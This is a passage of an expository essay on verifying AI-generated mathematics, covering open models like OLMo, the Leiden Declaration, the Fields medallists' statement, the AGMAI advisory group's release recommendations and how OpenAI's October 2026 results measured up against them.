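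With all this, a researcher can search the training data for a test question, or find the stage at which a model learned to answer it. One version, OLMo 3 RL-Zero, helps with the question that the Qwen experiments left open because, according to the *Olmo 3 Technical Report Summary*, it lets researchers study how the original training data affect what a model gains from later training with rewards. Ai2 trained it with random rewards and saw no improvement, which suggests that the gains from real rewards did not come only from the model recalling answers it had already seen.

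Fully open models are well behind the best ones. In March 2025, Ai2 announced that OLMo 2 32B was the first fully open model to beat GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini on a set of academic tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). GPT-3.5 Turbo was two years old by then. The Decoder's *OLMo 2 32B sets a new standard for true open source LLMs* reported an estimate that open models trail closed ones by about 18 months. Ai2 trained OLMo 2 32B on up to 6 trillion tokens, which works out to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model.

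Open-weight models are closer than OLMo to the leading closed models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six or seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. However, Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, reported that a US government evaluation in May found the overall gap widening. These comparisons cover only released models, so the gap between OLMo and the best unreleased models must be larger, but outsiders can't measure it.

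A technique that helps a small open model may not help a much larger one, so experiments on OLMo can't confirm how OpenAI or Anthropic built their latest systems. Testing whether a technique works at that scale would take a fully open model of similar size. In October 2026, Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, open software for training larger models efficiently, but the computing power to train one that large would still be expensive.

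## What mathematicians ask of AI companies and how the companies respond

Rebuilding one of OpenAI's or Anthropic's internal models would cost far more than a mathematics department could pay, so mathematicians have proposed what a company should publish when it announces a result from a model that nobody else can run. Their proposals are the most developed of their kind so far, and OpenAI followed some of them in October 2026.

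### From the Leiden Declaration to the Fields medallists

The first proposals came from a conference at Leiden University in the Netherlands in September 2025, where about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, historians and others discussed the growing use of machines in mathematics. A working group of 16 then spent eight months on the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026). They published it on 2 June, and the International Mathematical Union, the main worldwide organisation for mathematics, endorsed it.

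The working group asked authors to add a section called "Tool and computational resource disclosure" to their papers, listing the language models, proof assistants (such as Lean) and other software they used. It said human authors should remain responsible for a result's correctness and citations, even if a machine did most of the work. The group also said that press releases and blog posts cannot replace peer review, and asked companies that work with mathematicians to meet the same standards. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist in the group, thought disclosure might be the easiest item to put into practice, according to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*.

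Disclosure is most useful when readers can use the same tool. If an author names an internal model, readers learn where the proof supposedly came from but can't test that claim.

The working group also wrote that, in principle, nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a mathematical argument. A proof from a secret model can meet this standard, but how the model works may stay private much longer than the proof. *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026) reports an example from Jim Portegies, who convened the group. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three difficult competition problems, but the company took more than a year to publish the methods in a peer-reviewed journal.

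The argument became much more heated after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution on 8 September. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a joint statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which one of them shared on his blog (Tao, 2026). They argued that mathematicians value famous problems mainly because solving one usually requires a new idea, which other people then spend years simplifying and teaching. They warned that if companies mass-produce answers, the solutions may come without the understanding. They also complained that companies rushed to announce results without proper write-ups or citations of earlier work.

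Thousands of mathematicians endorsed the statement within a week, but it contained no specific rules for companies. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, was dissatisfied mainly with what it left out. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Doğan wrote that nobody should have expected large corporations to share mathematicians' goals.

### The advisory group

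OpenAI responded to the medallists' statement by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians and OpenAI agreed to set up an independent group instead, and the mathematicians invited others to join, according to the group's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The group, known as AGMAI, has nine members, including the Fields medallists Martin Hairer, Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. The Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, New Jersey, hosts it.

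AGMAI announced itself on 21 September. In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, posted the same day, OpenAI said that a model it had started training on 28 August had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. OpenAI had not yet published the solutions, and AGMAI's first task was to advise it on how to publish them.

Some mathematicians suspected that OpenAI controlled the group. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) replied that the members were unpaid, that nobody else took part in their discussions, and that the institute provided their legal and technical support. He said they had signed nothing that limited what they could say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality requirements. The group offers advice to any AI company that wants it, its member Melanie Matchett Wood told The Harvard Crimson (*Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group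 Advising AI Companies on Research Standards*, 2026).

The group is independent but has no power over the companies. Hairer accepted that the companies could ignore its advice or use it for publicity, and that nine people could not represent all mathematicians. In a comment on his post, Jerome Buzzi doubted that advising the companies was useful, since they could easily have hired mathematicians to help them meet academic standards if they had wanted to. Hairer joined partly because he thought mathematicians could hardly complain about the companies' "abject levels of scholarship" if they refused to explain how to do better.

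### What the group recommended

AGMAI published its recommendations on 29 September, after receiving more than 600 replies to a survey. It reported that "a clear plurality" supported the recommendations, which may be less than half. Anyone could answer the survey, so the result reflects the views of concerned mathematicians better than those of the whole profession.

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other scientists cannot use. The rest of the document is for companies that still test problems on such models.

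AGMAI wants companies that already have significant results to release them as soon as possible. Otherwise, a doctoral student may spend another year on a problem that a company has solved. If a mathematician fully understands a proof and takes responsibility for it, the usual rules apply, so the mathematician posts a preprint, submits it to a journal and gives talks about it.

Most of the recommendations concern proofs that nobody understands yet. The company should search the literature and cite the papers that first introduced the ideas, even if its model found them independently. It should also use a model to rewrite each proof as a conventional paper with a readable introduction. AGMAI doubted that current models could do this as well as a mathematician, but thought companies should still try.

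The group wants companies to put the papers in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls. The repository should give each paper a permanent identifier and record later changes. Otherwise, a company could replace a faulty proof with a corrected one, and readers who had cited the first version might not know.

Mathematicians ask companies to give, for every result, the model's name, the prompts, at least a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated computing cost. They want companies to formalise the proof as far as possible and say clearly which parts a computer has checked. AGMAI also asked for the separate file needed by Comparator, Lean's tool for checking that code proves the right statement.

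When a company releases many results at once, it should explain how it chose the problems and how many others of similar difficulty the model failed to solve.

Finally, companies should pay for some of the work needed to understand their proofs. AGMAI preferred to have non-profit institutions that already have procedures for awarding grants distribute the money, rather than do so itself or let the companies do it.

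### How OpenAI's release compares

A week later, OpenAI released its October results, saying that it had consulted AGMAI and drawn on these recommendations.

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did on 6 October | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Said it was important to continue | Not met |
| Release significant results as soon as possible | Published 15 days after announcing that it had over 100 | Met, as far as outsiders can tell |
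| Cite earlier ideas and write conventional papers | Published papers and promised better citations and explanations in future | Partly met |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own repository on GitHub, with a record of changes | Not met |
| Give the model's name, prompts, summarised reasoning, time and cost for each result | Did not name the model; gave prompts and summaries for ten results, and estimates of computing time | Partly met |
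| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Shared Lean code for many proofs and promised more | Partly met |
| Report failures and how it chose the problems | Gave the number of problems tried, but no list of failures | Partly met |
| Pay for work on human understanding | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes | Partly met |

OpenAI had only a week to respond to the recommendations, which is a fair excuse for some of the gaps. Finding a repository run by mathematicians takes time, and OpenAI said it was still looking for one that met AGMAI's guidelines. Writing good citations for hundreds of papers also takes a lot of work.

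Publishing the prompts should have been much easier. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. For most of them, then, OpenAI probably had just one short text to publish. It published the prompts for ten of the 372 results. OpenAI might worry that its prompts would help competitors, but it didn't give this as a reason.

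The summaries of the model's reasoning are also weaker evidence than the recommendation may suggest. OpenAI calls them "reasoning traces" in its repository. Leech and colleagues consider that name misleading because the summaries are compressed accounts of the model's attempts. A summary can leave out a hint from a staff member or many dead ends, and readers can't compare it with the original log.

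Progress on formal proofs is harder to measure. Leech and colleagues reported that 42% of the problems had complete Lean proofs. But Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises an article in The Verge, attributes to OpenAI a count of 300 formalised results out of 719 manuscripts, which is also about 42%. The percentage therefore probably refers to manuscripts, and 156, which is 42% of 372, may undercount the problems with Lean proofs.

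A company that followed all the recommendations on releasing results would provide good evidence that its results were correct, and of where they came from and how often its model succeeded. But the recommendations don't include releasing the training data, training code or weights, so a company could follow them all without letting anyone test its explanation of why the model is so good at mathematics.

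Hairer had expected companies to use AGMAI's advice for publicity, and OpenAI's announcement gives this some support. It mentions the consultation with AGMAI near the top and links to the recommendations, but its own text leaves out AGMAI's request that companies stop this kind of testing altogether.

### The argument about unequal access

The case for stopping draws on concerns raised by several groups of mathematicians. A few companies have models that can solve research problems but let only their own staff use them, which creates a two-tier science. The companies' announcements also make work for people who had no say in them. A company that relies on mathematicians' problems and published ideas should not put them at a disadvantage and leave them to do the checking. It should therefore give everyone comparable access or keep its private models away from open research problems.

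The First Proof exercise gave good evidence that the companies' internal models were ahead of the public ones. But the lead can be short. According to Alpöge, a rival's public model soon reproduced about half of OpenAI's August results.

Scientists have always had unequal equipment, so that alone doesn't support the claim about a two-tier science. But they often share the best equipment. Astronomers anywhere, for example, can apply to use the Hubble Space Telescope, and panels of other astronomers rank the proposals without being told who wrote them. A mathematician outside OpenAI has no similar way to apply for time on its internal model.

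Mathematicians also usually give most of the credit to whoever proves a theorem first. Someone who has worked on a problem for five years can lose that credit in an afternoon to a company with a better model. The Leiden Declaration adds that people who lack such tools, or refuse on principle to use them, may lose out in hiring and funding.

The announcements create work for others. In the position paper *AI and Mathematical Research*, Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026) argue that nobody should shift the effort of presenting and verifying AI results onto the scientific community without its agreement. By OpenAI's count, 419 of the 719 remaining manuscripts had no formalised main result at the time of the report. At a week per manuscript, checking those 419 would take one expert about eight years.

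Nobody has to read these papers, and AI models can help check them, but a student working on one of the problems has to find out whether OpenAI's solution is correct. If it is wrong and everyone assumes it is right, people may abandon a problem that is still open.

The claim about fairness is less convincing for published work. Mathematicians publish theorems so that anyone can use them, and they don't normally expect a share of the credit for every later result. Companies can meet much of their obligation to mathematicians by citing their sources properly.

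Alfes and colleagues compare the misuse of unpublished research to front-running, in which a broker who knows a client is about to buy a share buys it first. They want AI providers to keep users' unpublished ideas away from their own research, with barriers that independent auditors can inspect. Such barriers would have been useful in Buckmaster's dispute with OpenAI over his private drafts.

Even if all these claims are right, it isn't clear that a company should either give everyone equal access or stop. Giving everyone the model would reduce the inequality but could greatly increase the number of proofs to check. In June, according to Sloman, journal editors were already receiving more AI proofs than they could vet. Some employees also fear that their companies' most powerful models are too dangerous to release.

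If companies stopped testing private models on open problems, they would avoid scooping mathematicians during development. But mathematicians would lose the correct theorems these tests produce and get less warning of what the next public model could do. OpenAI said the speed of its internal model's progress had surprised its own mathematicians, so outsiders would probably have been even less prepared for its release.

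An arrangement like the one for Hubble would avoid some of these problems. An independent panel could choose outside mathematicians to use an internal model while the company's staff watch for misuse. The mathematicians could then replicate claims about the model's ability directly, by testing it on problems they choose. But they might have to share unpublished ideas with the company, so they would need the kind of protection that Alfes and colleagues describe.

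### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI says it wants to give scientists its best tools and is working to release the model behind the October results. It argues that it has to keep testing internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop those tools faster.

This is a good reason to test the models on hard mathematics, but not necessarily on famous unsolved problems. Questions that mathematicians have already answered, like First Proof's, can measure a model's ability without taking a discovery away from anyone. AGMAI's request might rule out even these questions, if they count as "advanced mathematical problems".

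Open problems are useful as a test because there are thousands of them, nobody has to solve them in advance, and a model can't have memorised a solution that nobody has found. A company could therefore reasonably test a model on some of them, but these advantages don't explain why it needs to try 4,000 before letting anyone else use the model.

OpenAI has promised to release the model, which would eventually address much of the complaint about access. But to replicate the October success rate, outsiders would need the same version of the model and a new set of problems.

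### Objections from mathematicians and scientists

The complaints about AI companies cover several different problems, and solving one may do little for the others.

| Concern | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Outsiders can't run the model or see most of its prompts | Access to the model, full logs and a list of failures |
| Credit | A proof uses an earlier idea without citing it | Literature searches and protection for private drafts |
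| Training | A model solves the problem that a student was using to learn research | Different thesis problems and new ways to judge students |
| Understanding | A proof is correct, but nobody can explain it | Better write-ups, talks and funding for people to study it |

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, responded mainly to the complaint about understanding. In his reply, which Proofs and Prompts published with Doğan's, he argued that mathematicians have changed their idea of understanding whenever they got new tools, as when they moved from geometric constructions to algebra and later to computer-assisted proofs. They also accepted the classification of finite simple groups, although its proof runs to thousands of pages and no one person could easily absorb it all. He sees building on formally verified AI proofs as another such step.

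Nguyen is right that mathematicians already use many theorems they haven't fully digested. But people wrote the proof of the classification over decades, and others could ask experts about each part. If a model produces a proof of similar length in a few days, there may be no such experts.

He also compares mathematical problems to finding longitude at sea, which once took great ingenuity and now takes only a satellite receiver, and he argues that nobody regrets the change. The example supports his point about obsolete skills, but it also supports the demand for access, since anyone can buy a receiver. Sailors would have had more reason to complain if one shipping company had kept satellite navigation to itself and announced only its ships' positions.

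Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, did not sign the medallists' statement and explained why in a blog post on 17 September. Within days he had joined AGMAI, whose recommendations are more specific than the statement and in some ways more demanding. His decision not to sign therefore doesn't show that he opposes rules for AI companies.

Lior Pachter, a computational biologist who spent 18 years in Berkeley's mathematics department, agreed with the medallists about the companies but objected to their description of the mathematics profession (*Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, 2026). The medallists had written that students and ideas were the profession's most precious resources and that mathematicians nurtured them "with great care". Pachter listed people the profession had treated badly, most of them connected to the field of the Navier–Stokes problem.

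Juliusz Schauder, whose methods are still important in that field, could not get a university post in Poland because of antisemitism and taught in a secondary school. He asked mathematicians abroad for help after the Nazis came to power, but many declined, and the Germans later murdered him. Karen Uhlenbeck, who in 2019 became the first woman to win the Abel Prize, was told early in her career that "people did not hire women". Julia Robinson did important work on Hilbert's tenth problem, but Berkeley gave her a proper post only after she was elected to the US National Academy of Sciences in 1976. OpenAI's October release includes a paper on a version of Hilbert's tenth problem.

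This history is a good reason to doubt that returning to the old system would be enough to protect students. It doesn't weaken the case for publishing prompts or failures, because readers need that information however mathematicians have treated one another. Pachter also pointed out that the medallists criticised companies for rushing but admitted that they hadn't had time to consult more widely themselves. AGMAI's survey partly addressed Pachter's criticism.

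Doğan also argued that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish, so it would be odd to blame machines for becoming very good at producing them.

At a summit at Harvard on 22 and 23 October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry discussed how to change those incentives. Their report, *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (Harvard CMSA, 2026), recommends giving less weight to the first proof of a theorem, especially when someone could get the argument from an AI tool with little effort. It also recommends that departments give more credit for good explanations, new questions and work on shared libraries of formal proofs, and that they value a person's own proof or partial progress even if an AI model has produced the same result.

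The participants suggested that departments might let job applicants leave future plans out of their research statements. They gave no reason, but an applicant might reasonably fear that someone with a powerful model would carry out the plans first.

These changes would help with credit and training without any action by the AI companies. They would also reduce the harm to a mathematician when a private model reaches a result first. But they wouldn't help anyone find out how the model reached it. The participants also called for lasting partnerships with industry, guided by mathematicians, which is a more cooperative approach than AGMAI's opening request.

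### Similar rules in other sciences

Scientific journals in many fields have adopted rules on disclosing the use of AI. In 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors told authors to describe how they had used AI tools and not to list chatbots as authors. Mathematical organisations have similar policies. The London Mathematical Society links to its own from its summary of the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026).

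These rules are usually much less detailed than AGMAI's. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, points out that journals ask researchers whether they used AI but not which of their choices it influenced. An AI system may now help a biologist decide what to study. Trattner proposes that researchers keep a short record of these decisions as they work. Such a record would be better evidence of a result's origin than a summary written afterwards, when people already know which ideas succeeded.

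Medicine also has an older rule that resembles AGMAI's request to report failures. Drug companies sometimes published their successful trials but not the others. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial publicly before enrolling the first patient, as a condition of publication. Some researchers still register late or fail to publish, but anyone can look for registered trials that never led to a paper.

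An AI company could do something similar by registering its list of problems before it runs the model. If it didn't want competitors to see the list, it could publish a cryptographic commitment first and reveal the list with the results. Readers could then confirm that the company had chosen its 4,000 problems in advance, provided it had not registered several lists and revealed only the one with the best results.

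Medical journals can insist that drug companies register their trials because the companies want doctors to read about them there. Mathematicians have less influence over companies that publish results themselves, though they control some prizes. The Clay Mathematics Institute will normally consider a solution to one of its Millennium Prize problems only after it has been published in a suitable journal or similar outlet, two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. Those conditions give experts time to look for mistakes, but they don't require the winner to say how many attempts a model needed or what people told it to do.
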